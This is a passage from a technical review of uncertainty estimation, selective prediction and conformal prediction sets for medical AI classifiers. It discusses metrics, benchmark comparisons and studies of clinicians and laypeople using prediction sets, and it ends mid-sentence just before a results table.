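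For a particular use, error rates at a few stated coverages are easier to act on than summary scores such as AURC. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports both for a language model. The model's AURC was 0.0128, its excess AURC 0.0100 and its AUGRC 0.0105. It was wrong on 7.3% of all 1,218 answers and on 2.6% of the 80% in which it was most confident.

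### Calibration error and the AUROC for detecting mistakes

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model can have a low error and still be unable to pick out its own mistakes. For example, if 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is well calibrated, but it can't separate the cases it is likely to get wrong from the rest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking of cases.

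A badly calibrated model can still rank its cases well. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained two versions of a medical image model, one that wrote its answers as text and one that gave a probability for each possible answer. On 200 images of organs and tissues, the text version's confidence was off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the other version. But its confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well, with a score of 0.094 compared with 0.086 for the other version. The text version's poor calibration would therefore matter mainly to a department that refers cases below a fixed confidence threshold.

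The AUROC for detecting mistakes, or *failure AUROC*, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It doesn't measure how many answers are wrong. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. The method with the best failure AUROC (0.798) also had the worst AURC (0.085), because it made more mistakes overall.

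Rare diseases give a more extreme example. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked eight small language models to rank possible diagnoses from patients' clinical findings. For ultrarare diseases, the top diagnosis was right for at most 4.6% of patients. Even with a perfect failure AUROC, a system that answered for 10% of these patients would be right at most 46% of the time.

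Traub and colleagues show how ranking and accuracy combine. If *A* is the failure AUROC and *a* is the accuracy, then

AUGRC = (1 − *A*) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

A model with 60% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.104. One with 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of only 0.8 has an AUGRC of 0.011. (The formula assumes a continuous curve, so it gives 0.05 rather than 0.06 for the ten cases.)

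### Low error rates when disease is rare

In screening, a model can have a very low selective risk and still miss most of the disease. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) used a Canadian dataset of 5,997 breast screening cases, of which 149 (2.5%) had cancer. A model that called every case normal would be wrong only 2.5% of the time. If a model instead dismissed 5,400 of the cases as normal, including 100 with cancer, its error rate among the dismissed cases would be 1.9%, but it would have missed two thirds of the cancers.

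Syed and Yasaei (2026) found something similar with recorded alarms from intensive care monitors. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, they trained a model to silence false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. They counted each alarm once for each of three training runs, which gave 4,323 genuine alarms. With a limit of 10% on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, the model silenced 10,138 alarms. Of these, 690 (6.8%) were genuine, which was 16% of all genuine alarms. With a 5% limit, it silenced 105 genuine alarms, or 2.4% of all genuine alarms.

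A screening system therefore needs a limit on the share of disease it misses as well as on its error rate. With a target sensitivity of 98%, the model from Shafie and colleagues could dismiss 19.7% of the Canadian cases, far fewer than a limit on the error rate alone would allow.

### Choosing a threshold with a bound on its error

A threshold picked from a risk-coverage curve may look good only because of luck with the test cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that accounts for this. It requires labelled cases held back from training, a target error rate and a tolerated probability *δ* of exceeding that target.

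For each candidate threshold, the software counts the accepted cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*. It then finds the error rate *b* that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. If the true error rate were *b*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors would be only *δ*, so *b* is an upper bound on the true rate with confidence 1 − *δ*. The software looks for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping *b* within the target.

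With two errors in 200 accepted cases, the observed error rate is 1% and the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3.1%. Smaller samples give weaker evidence. The system's five most confident predictions on the ten radiographs were all correct, but the upper bound on the true error rate for such predictions is 45%.

Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the method divides *δ* by the number of thresholds it tries. Suppose the target error rate is 5% with 95% confidence, and the accepted cases contain no errors. Testing one threshold then requires 59 accepted cases, while testing 10 requires 104. Syed and Yasaei had 885 candidate rules, which raises the requirement to 191. When they chose a rule on one part of their data and checked the bound on another, only 1 of 15 runs produced an acceptable rule at the 5% limit. Choosing in advance which candidates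 to test raised that to 8 of 15.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on small photographs, using about 5,000 to choose the threshold and about 5,000 more for testing. With a target error rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, the network gave an answer for 79% of the test photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

The bound assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same population as future patients. Several images of one patient are not independent, so Shafie and colleagues count each screening case once. The bound for a threshold chosen at one hospital may not hold at another with different patients or equipment. It applies to the average over accepted cases rather than to any one patient. Investigators can use the same calculation to bound the share of cancers missed, but *n* is then the number of cancers. Even if a model missed none of the 149 cancers in the Canadian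 dataset, the 95% bound on its miss rate would be 2%.

### When abstention harms a subgroup

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom abstention does not help. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets but often did little for the accuracy of the lowest-accuracy group, and sometimes lowered it.

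In one dataset of 156,848 chest radiographs, the task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. As with pneumothorax, a model can learn to rely on the chest tube used in treatment. It then fails on patients with an effusion but no tube or other device, whose effusion may still be undiagnosed. As the model abstained more, accuracy in its worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. At every threshold, accuracy in this group was lower than it would have been if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread randomly across the groups.

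Abstention removes the least confident answers, both right and wrong. Suppose a model is right on 40 patients in a group and wrong on 60, and it abstains on 25 of each. It is now right on 15 of the remaining 50, so its accuracy in the group has dropped from 40% to 30%. Jones and colleagues proved that, if confidence has a symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape, abstention steadily raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below. The worst group in the chest radiographs started above 50%, but the theorem did not apply because the group's distribution was not symmetric and had a longer tail of confident errors.

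They also trained models to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst. These models had more similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and abstaining improved accuracy in the worst group on every dataset. This training method requires someone to label the groups in the training data, which is difficult if nobody has noticed the problem yet.

The same can happen with rare conditions. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predicted 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One model, MedFuse, combined health records with chest radiographs. Its average AUC was 0.739, but this fell to 0.705 when averaged over a range of abstention thresholds. Its calibration error was 2.1% overall but 49.2% among patients who had the condition being predicted.

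Even a perfectly calibrated model can produce a figure as high as 49.2%, such as the model that gives every patient an accurate 10% risk. Among the patients who have the condition, the gap between its stated 10% and the actual 100% is 90 points. The figure is therefore more useful as a sign that patients with rare conditions often get a confident "no", which an abstention rule will not catch, than as a measure of calibration. Conditions with a larger gap also tended to gain less from abstention, or to lose more. Giving rare conditions more weight in training narrowed the gap, but the improvements in selective prediction were inconsistent and rarely statistically significant for individual conditions.

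### Scoring the team instead of the model

A risk-coverage curve leaves out what happens to the referred cases. On its own, it favours a model that refers every case, because such a model makes no errors. Konuk and colleagues addressed this by also counting the clinicians' errors. Their *joint risk* is the number of errors the model makes on the cases it keeps, plus the number clinicians make on the cases it refers, divided by the total number of cases.

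Suppose a doctor reads the ten radiographs from earlier and is wrong only on those ranked third and fifth by the model's confidence. Working alone, the model and the doctor each make two errors. If the model refers its five least confident cases, the team makes no errors. If it refers six, the doctor also reads the fifth-ranked case and gets it wrong. Each further referral uses the doctor's time without preventing any errors, and referring the third-ranked case adds a second error.

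Konuk and colleagues found this pattern in ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. Sixty-six doctors had assessed the images, about 14 for each examination. At its best referral rate, every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone, but referring more cases made the results worse. The best rate varied greatly by method, with one doing best when the model kept 60% of the cases and another when it kept 95%.

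On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the teams scored about 4% higher on F1 than the model or the doctors alone, and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. But in general the teams had to refer more cases when the hospital or the equipment was new, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not work on new data.

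The best results are probably somewhat optimistic because they use the referral rates that turned out to work best, while a hospital would have to choose a rate in advance. The study also combined the model's output with assessments doctors had already made, so the team accuracy is simulated and assumes that doctors would read a case the same way after a referral.

Later work scores these systems in more detail. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) plots the team's AUC against coverage separately for different groups of patients, using images of skin lesions. This could reveal whether one group falls behind while the team improves on average. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system that can assign a case to the AI, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who can see the AI's output. Coverage alone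 is not enough to describe such a system, because two systems with the same coverage can show clinicians the AI's output on very different numbers of referred cases.

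## Which uncertainty methods perform best on medical images

No uncertainty method has reliably beaten plain softmax confidence at identifying a medical image classifier's errors. Deep ensembles come closest, but most of their advantage comes from making fewer errors. The ranking of the other methods changes with the dataset, the metric and training details.

### Recent comparisons on skin lesions and brain tumours

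Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, compared five methods with softmax confidence on images of skin lesions. They pooled 92,092 images from 18 sources, used the same base network for every method and tested on 5,920 images. The five methods were dropout, an ensemble and three less common ones. *DropConnect* switches off connections between units instead of the units themselves. *Flipout* learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws from it. *DUQ* runs the network once and measures how far an image lies from the typical image of each class.

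These are the results for separating malignant from non-malignant lesions:

| Method | Networks trained | Runs per image | Accuracy | Calibration error | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | 91.1% | 0.035 | 0.881 | 0.016 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 92.6% | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.012 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 5 | 92.7% | 0.043 | 0.877 | 0.014 |
| DropConnect | 1 | 5 | 92.7% | 0.057 | 0.885 | 0.014 |
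| Flipout | 1 | 5 | 86.8% | 0.020 | 0.842 | 0.034 |
| DUQ | 1 | 1 | 90.9% | 0.033 | 0.879 | 0.017 |

Every method except Flipout, whose training was unstable, had a failure AUROC within 0.008 of that of softmax confidence. Each of these models made only about 430 to 540 errors on the test images, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The methods also tended to flag the same lesions. The rank correlation between their uncertainty scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.91 and was highest between the ensemble and DUQ, which needs one run per image while the ensemble needs five. For all the methods, uncertainty scores fell instead of rising on lesions that nearly every model got wrong, so switching methods would not send those lesions to a clinician.

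The ensemble's clearest advantage was in calibration, but temperature scaling can produce a similar improvement with almost no extra computation. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a brain tumour classifier from about 0.07 to 0.02 in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026).

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout, an ensemble of five networks and a combination of the two. The networks used MRI scans to predict the grade and two genetic features of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. All three methods detected errors better than chance, but none was consistently best. For one genetic feature, the combination had the best AURC, while dropout alone had the best average precision, which is high when the most uncertain cases are mostly errors. For the other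 feature, the dropout model made about 23 errors in 230 patients, too few to tell similar methods apart.

Results are similar on everyday photographs. On ImageNet, *probly* (2026) found that a single network was "highly competitive" in selective prediction and evidential methods consistently did worse.

### Fewer errors or better ranking

An ensemble can improve AURC by making fewer errors or by ranking its errors better. Traub and colleagues' formula, which calculates AUGRC from accuracy and failure AUROC, can separate these effects. For the skin lesions, it gives an AUGRC of 0.0136 for the softmax network and 0.0103 for the ensemble. A model with the ensemble's accuracy but the softmax network's failure AUROC would score 0.0109. Better accuracy therefore accounts for about 80% of the ensemble's gain, and for about 70% when the same models sorted lesions into five diagnoses. On the two-class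 task, dropout had a slightly lower failure AUROC than softmax confidence, so all of its gain came from accuracy.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found the same pattern on a wider range of images. They tested nine confidence scores, including softmax, on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, breast ultrasound, chest radiographs and retinal photographs. Combining three networks raised classification performance on all six, by between 0.002 and 0.019 in accuracy or AUC. Neither this nor any other method consistently improved the ranking of errors. They got the same result when they repeated the less compute-intensive comparisons with two other network designs.

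Softmax confidence was still far from reliable at catching errors. Its AUROC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a threshold that flagged 20% of correct predictions, it missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

Whether an ensemble prevents an error or flags it makes no difference to patients, but it matters to developers, who may be able to get the same accuracy from one better network. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a small convolutional network with a pretrained vision transformer on images of lymph node tissue that might contain breast cancer. With softmax confidence as the score, the AURC was 0.0101 for the convolutional network and about 0.0001 for the transformer. Changing the uncertainty method on the convolutional network did not improve the AURC by nearly as much.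 Across the paper's datasets, the transformer did better because it was more accurate, and it ranked errors about as well as the convolutional network did.

### How the order changes

Jaeger and colleagues tested a dozen confidence scores on six datasets, only one of which was medical (images of lymph node tissue). They also tested the scores on blurred and otherwise corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and entirely new classes. No score from the literature beat the baseline, softmax confidence, across this range of tests. However, they counted softmax confidence averaged over 50 dropout runs as a version of the baseline, and they didn't test deep ensembles.

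A method's advantage on one set of images may not hold on another. On tissue images from familiar hospitals, averaging over dropout runs improved the convolutional network's AURC from 0.0101 to 0.0069. At an unfamiliar hospital, it worsened the AURC from 0.143 to 0.151 for the convolutional network and from 0.063 to 0.304 for the transformer. *ConfidNet*, a second network that learns to estimate the probability the first assigns to the correct answer, beat softmax confidence at both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals with the convolutional network. But on photographs from wildlife cameras, its AURC was more than twice as high as softmax's.

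Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) reported an even larger reversal in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained networks on 35,126 retinal photographs from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India. The table gives the AUC for four of their 12 methods, before referral and after referring the most uncertain 70% of images. *Mean-field variational inference* is the general approach behind Flipout.

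| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 55.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 65.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 67.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 93.0% |

Mean-field variational inference was the worst of the four methods on the American images but the only one whose AUC rose after referral on the Indian images. The results also depend on the metric used, as dropout's AUC on the Indian images fell by nearly 29 points after referral while its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.2%.

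In *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023) used lymph node slides from five Dutch clinics. They split the clinics into familiar and new ones in two ways. In the first split, the new clinics used a scanner that was also in the training data, and in the second they used scanners that were not. The scores below are balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), averaged over all rejection rates, so higher is better.

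| Method | First division, familiar clinics | First division, new clinics | Second division, familiar clinics | Second division, new clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.911 | 0.938 | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.912 | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.961 |
| Variational inference | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.964 |

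Each method beat the single network in three of the four settings and lost in the other. The ensemble lost by the smallest margin, 0.002, while dropout lost by 0.019. Mehrtens and colleagues concluded that no method was best overall but recommended ensembles for their consistency. Even that conclusion is tentative, because the familiar test set had only two slides from each clinic. In the first column, the single network's score varied more between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.019) than scores varied between methods.

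### Why the benchmarks disagree

Results differ between studies partly because researchers train the softmax baseline differently. Band et al. and Bernhardt et al. used the same American retinal photographs. Band et al. trained the single network without dropout, and the dropout network's AUC was 4 points higher. Bernhardt et al. trained every network with dropout, and the only difference was whether it stayed on during use. The AUC was 0.899 either way. Much of dropout's apparent benefit in the first study may therefore have come from better training rather than from measuring uncertainty.

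Tuning also affects how the methods rank. DUQ nearly matched the baseline's accuracy on skin lesions, but Bernhardt and colleagues could not find settings that worked well on the retinal photographs, where its AUC was only 0.730. Band and colleagues tried more than 400 configurations, which few hospitals or small research groups could afford. Researchers can also choose settings to suit a goal other than finding errors. For example, *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, on head and neck cancer, used the dropout rate that gave the best AUC for predicting patients' outcomes.

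The number of runs also differs, from 5 for dropout in the skin lesion study to 50 in the study by Jaeger and colleagues. In segmentation, where a model outlines a structure, *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that giving dropout many more runs than test-time augmentation could make the two methods tie or reverse their ranking.

Rounding can put softmax at a disadvantage, because very confident predictions may all round to a probability of exactly 1 and can then no longer be ranked. When Jaeger and colleagues stored the transformer's outputs for the lymph node tissue with 16 bits instead of 32, its failure AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.886. They recommend using 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

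Wrong labels in the training data affect some methods more than others. Mehrtens and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in one experiment, and in another flipped labels only for tissue at tumour edges, where pathologists are most likely to disagree. Across their label-noise experiments, dropout and variational inference often did worse than a single network. Ensembles were generally more accurate than single networks, but they did not fix the calibration errors that the noise caused.

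Benchmarks also test different kinds of failure, and a method designed to recognise unfamiliar images can be poor at finding mistakes on familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues tested a method that measures an image's distance from the training data. It was among the best at detecting images from completely unrelated classes, but on tissue from familiar hospitals it did worse than softmax confidence on the same type of network, with an AURC of 0.0012 compared with 0.0001. Bernhardt and colleagues likewise found that methods known for better calibration or detection of unfamiliar images were not consistently better at finding errors on familiar ones.

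### Cost, benefit and what a hospital can conclude

AUGRC measures the rate of wrong answers left unreviewed, averaged over all referral rates. Per 1,000 skin lesions, the softmax network would leave about 13.6 wrong answers unreviewed, dropout about 11.0 and the ensemble about 10.3. The ensemble would therefore leave about three fewer than the softmax network, but it takes about five times as much computation. Dropout achieves most of that reduction without the extra training.

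More computation does not guarantee a better result. In the glioma study, the ensemble needed 5 runs per patient, dropout needed 30 and their combination needed 150, yet the combination was not consistently better. Running times also depend on the implementation. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), an ensemble of five took roughly four times as long as one dropout model.

A hospital cannot infer from these rankings which method will work best on its own images. It can reasonably start with softmax confidence and temperature scaling, and ask suppliers of more expensive methods to show that they improve on that baseline. An ensemble is the safest upgrade if the hospital can afford it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* recommends ensembles with added calibration, but says a comparison with an ordinary network is necessary because that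 network's probabilities are often already good estimates of uncertainty.

A hospital comparing methods should use its own images and a referral rate that its clinicians can handle. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the gains from rejecting uncertain images often slowed noticeably after the first 20%. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses a suitable design for testing a new score. It combines the score with softmax confidence and test-time augmentation, and measures whether the combination finds more errors than those two alone. A local test can still miss small differences between methods. If a model gets 9% of 1,000 test images wrong, there are only 90 errors to rank, which is enough to detect a score that fails badly but not to distinguish an ensemble from softmax confidence when their failure AUROCs differ by 0.008.

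## Conformal prediction sets for diagnosis

A *conformal prediction set* is a list of possible diagnoses, built to include the true one at a chosen long-run rate, such as 90% of cases. The list is usually longer when the prediction is less certain, much like a doctor's differential diagnosis. The method works with any trained classifier without retraining. It also mathematically guarantees the chosen rate, which softmax confidence, dropout and ensembles do not. Variants exist for other outputs, including the borders of organs on scans.

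### Building a set

The most common version is *split conformal prediction*, which Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) set out step by step in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. It needs a *calibration set* of labelled cases the model did not see in training. For each case, the software calculates a *nonconformity score*, which is higher the less the model's output agrees with the true diagnosis. The simplest score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.

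The software then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position *k* as a cutoff:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

Here *n* is the number of calibration cases, *α* is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% error rate, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the software scores every possible diagnosis as if it were the true one and lists those with scores at or below the cutoff.

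Suppose the cutoff for a skin lesion model is 0.85. A diagnosis then needs a probability of at least 0.15 to make the list.

| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Benign keratosis | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

A lesion with a 97% probability of being a mole would get a set containing only that diagnosis. Sets can also be empty. If a model spread its probability evenly over seven conditions, each would get about 14% and none would be included. An empty set can therefore mean that the model is as uncertain as possible, so software should flag empty sets as well as large ones.

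### What the guarantee says

If *X* is a new patient's image, *Y* the true diagnosis and *C*(*X*) the set, the guarantee is

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*

The proof starts by pooling the new patient's score for the true diagnosis with the 99 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other 99, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The list includes the true diagnosis when the rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance of happening.

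The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which reaches 90% coverage by producing long lists. In *Beyond Accuracy*, sets built from retinal models without conformal calibration contained the correct label for between 0% and 37% of images in the reported comparisons, and conformal calibration brought coverage close to the target.

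The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the same cutoff for many patients. In their test on images of nine types of colon tissue, 19% of calibrations with only 10 images gave coverage below 85%. This agrees with the theory. With 10 images, the cutoff is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten images come from the easiest 85% of cases. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The shortfall disappeared with 200 calibration images. With 99, the coverage from a single calibration typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

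### Rare diseases and subgroups

Set coverage can be 90% over all patients but much lower in a small group. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a population that is 95% white and 5% black. Sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients and still meet the 90% target. Mehrtens et al. found the same kind of imbalance between diagnoses in HAM10K, a collection of skin lesion images with seven conditions. Set coverage met the target overall, but was above it for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma.

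*Class-conditional* conformal prediction, also called *Mondrian* conformal prediction, calculates a separate cutoff for each diagnosis from the calibration cases that have it. Suppose a model tends to give real melanomas low probabilities, so that the melanoma cutoff is 0.93 instead of 0.85. The prediction set then includes melanoma for any lesion with at least a 7% probability of it. This misses fewer melanomas but also adds melanoma to the sets for many harmless moles. Developers can also calculate separate cutoffs for groups of patients.

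*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) shows how much larger prediction sets can become, using the task of distinguishing Parkinson's disease, the rarer atypical parkinsonian disorders and healthy controls. The model's most probable label was correct for 89% of all records but for only 53 of the 513 atypical ones (10%). Conformal sets built from the same probabilities contained the right label for 503 of those 513 and averaged 1.85 labels. A stricter version included the right label for all 513 but averaged 2.29 of the three possible labels, so it ruled out fewer than one label per set on average.

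Separate cutoffs also need enough cases of each disease. At a 10% error rate, the formula requires at least nine calibration cases per diagnosis, and at 1% it requires 99. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the diagnosis has to go on every list. Mehrtens and colleagues had 500 calibration images for HAM10K. A condition that made up 2% of them would have 10 images, the number that often fell short in the colon experiment. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to limit severe errors in three medical imaging settings. It could certify an overall 5% limit for COVID-19 images and for a skin lesion collection, but it had too few severe cases to support a claim for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Even zero observed errors would not have been enough to certify a 1% limit in any of the three settings.

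*Adaptive prediction sets* are designed for hard cases, where a single probability cutoff can make the set too small. To calculate the nonconformity score, the software ranks the diagnoses from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities, up to and including the true diagnosis. For the lesion in the table, the running totals are 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. With a cutoff of 0.98, its set has three diagnoses instead of two, while the set for the lesion with a 97% probability of being a mole still has one. A regularized version, RAPS, penalises unlikely diagnoses to keep the sets smaller.

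In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) calibrated RAPS on 25,000 images of everyday objects, and coverage stayed between about 95% and 98% across the set sizes they reported. But adaptive sets don't ensure equal coverage across diseases. When Mehrtens and colleagues used them for the skin lesions, coverage for melanoma still fell below the target. Vovk proved in 2012 that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the data.

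### Prostate biopsies and later medical uses

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, by Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), was an early large test of the method in medicine. They trained an AI system on prostate biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm and used class-conditional prediction sets with a 99.9% coverage target. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system made 14 errors in detecting cancer without the sets and one error with them, when it also flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist.

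A set that lists both "benign" and "cancer" cannot be wrong, so the errors fell because the system gave no single diagnosis in those 175 cases. The study also had too few biopsies to guarantee the 99.9% target. The standard formula needs at least 999 calibration cases per class, and the study had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. One error in 794 is still a low rate, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% if the biopsies are independent.

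Prediction sets were less decisive for grading the cancers on a five-point scale. Without them, the system disagreed with an experienced pathologist on 33% of 354 cancers. With an 80% coverage target, the sets missed the pathologist's grade in 18% of cancers, but only 37% of cancers got a single, correct grade. Pathologists disagree about grades too, and on a separate group of 87 biopsies, the 80% sets included 83% of the individual grades given by a panel of 23 specialists. Sets with more than one grade typically had two.

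Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including benign growths that look like cancer. The sets reduced errors from 44 to 3 but flagged 143 biopsies (80%) for a pathologist to review. They gave no correct single answers for the 108 benign lookalikes in the breakdown, although the system without the sets had been right on 74. No pathologist reread the flagged biopsies in the study. When the investigators assumed expert-level accuracy on the biopsies flagged in the ordinary test, the simulated team's AUC rose from 99.7% to 99.9%.

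Later studies have used prediction sets for harder choices between several diagnoses. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which covered four cancer classification tasks, the set contained the right label for 79.7% of the samples that the model misclassified. One breast cancer patient's set contained three subtypes with different HER2 status, which affects treatment, so the paper suggests further laboratory tests before doctors choose a drug. The 79.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how large the sets were, since sets that listed every subtype would reach 100%.

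*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* used a more demanding test, comparing the prediction sets with the range of labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too. A clinician would have to rule these out, and the coverage guarantee does not limit them.

### When the hospital or the patients change

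Exchangeability fails if new images differ from the calibration images. Olsson and colleagues trained their system on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on slides scanned with another. The prediction sets missed the correct diagnosis more often than they should have at every target error rate. Because exchangeability had failed, a statistical test that compared new predictions with those from calibration could detect the change. The test needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, and 10 or 12 for slides from a different laboratory and scanner.

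Mehrtens and colleagues found the same problem with lymph node slides. They trained and calibrated a model at three Dutch clinics, and set coverage fell below the target at two others. Coverage returned to the target after they recalibrated the model on 1,000 images from the new clinics. Recalibration requires someone to label new cases at each hospital. It restores coverage without making the model more accurate, so the sets may become larger.

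A change in disease frequency can also break the guarantee, even if the images look the same. Suppose the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 92% of healthy patients and 72% of patients with a disease. If 10% of patients have the disease, overall set coverage is 90%. In a specialist clinic where half of them have it, set coverage drops to 82%. Mehrtens and colleagues confirmed this effect by resampling their test images. They recommend weighting the calibration cases to match the expected disease frequency. Class-conditional cutoffs avoid the problem if each disease looks the same in both places, because the set coverage for each disease then doesn't depend on the mix of patients.

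### Experiments with people who used the sets

In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other a set of possible diagnoses. The group with sets was significantly more accurate. The advantage was 0.53 standard deviations in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than 10 years of experience. Adding a written explanation specific to the case improved accuracy further.

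This is encouraging, but the experiment used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which investigators simulate the AI. The experiment doesn't show how cardiologists would perform with the long or poorly chosen sets a real model can produce.

The participants in the larger experiments were laypeople. Cresswell and colleagues gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: recognising everyday objects shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Participants got no help, the model's three most probable answers, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the correct answer about equally often. On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than those with the top three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their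 length indicated to participants how certain the model was. There was no consistent effect on speed.

On two of the three tasks, however, the model alone was more accurate than people who used its prediction sets. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67% of the time, while people with sets were right 59% of the time. In a follow-up with longer sets (an average of 2.8 answers instead of 2.5), people were right 57% of the time.

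Zhang and colleagues tested much longer lists. They asked 600 laypeople to label photographs from 1,000 categories with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten answers, or with a RAPS set. Some photographs were heavily distorted to make them unlike the model's training data. On distorted photographs that were still easy for the model, all three kinds of help always included the right label. Yet people who saw sets were 80% accurate, compared with 90% for people who saw a single answer. The single-answer and top-ten displays also showed the model's confidence, which may explain part of the gap.

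Sets were more useful on distorted photographs that the model found hard. The results below are for those photographs, divided by the length of their sets:

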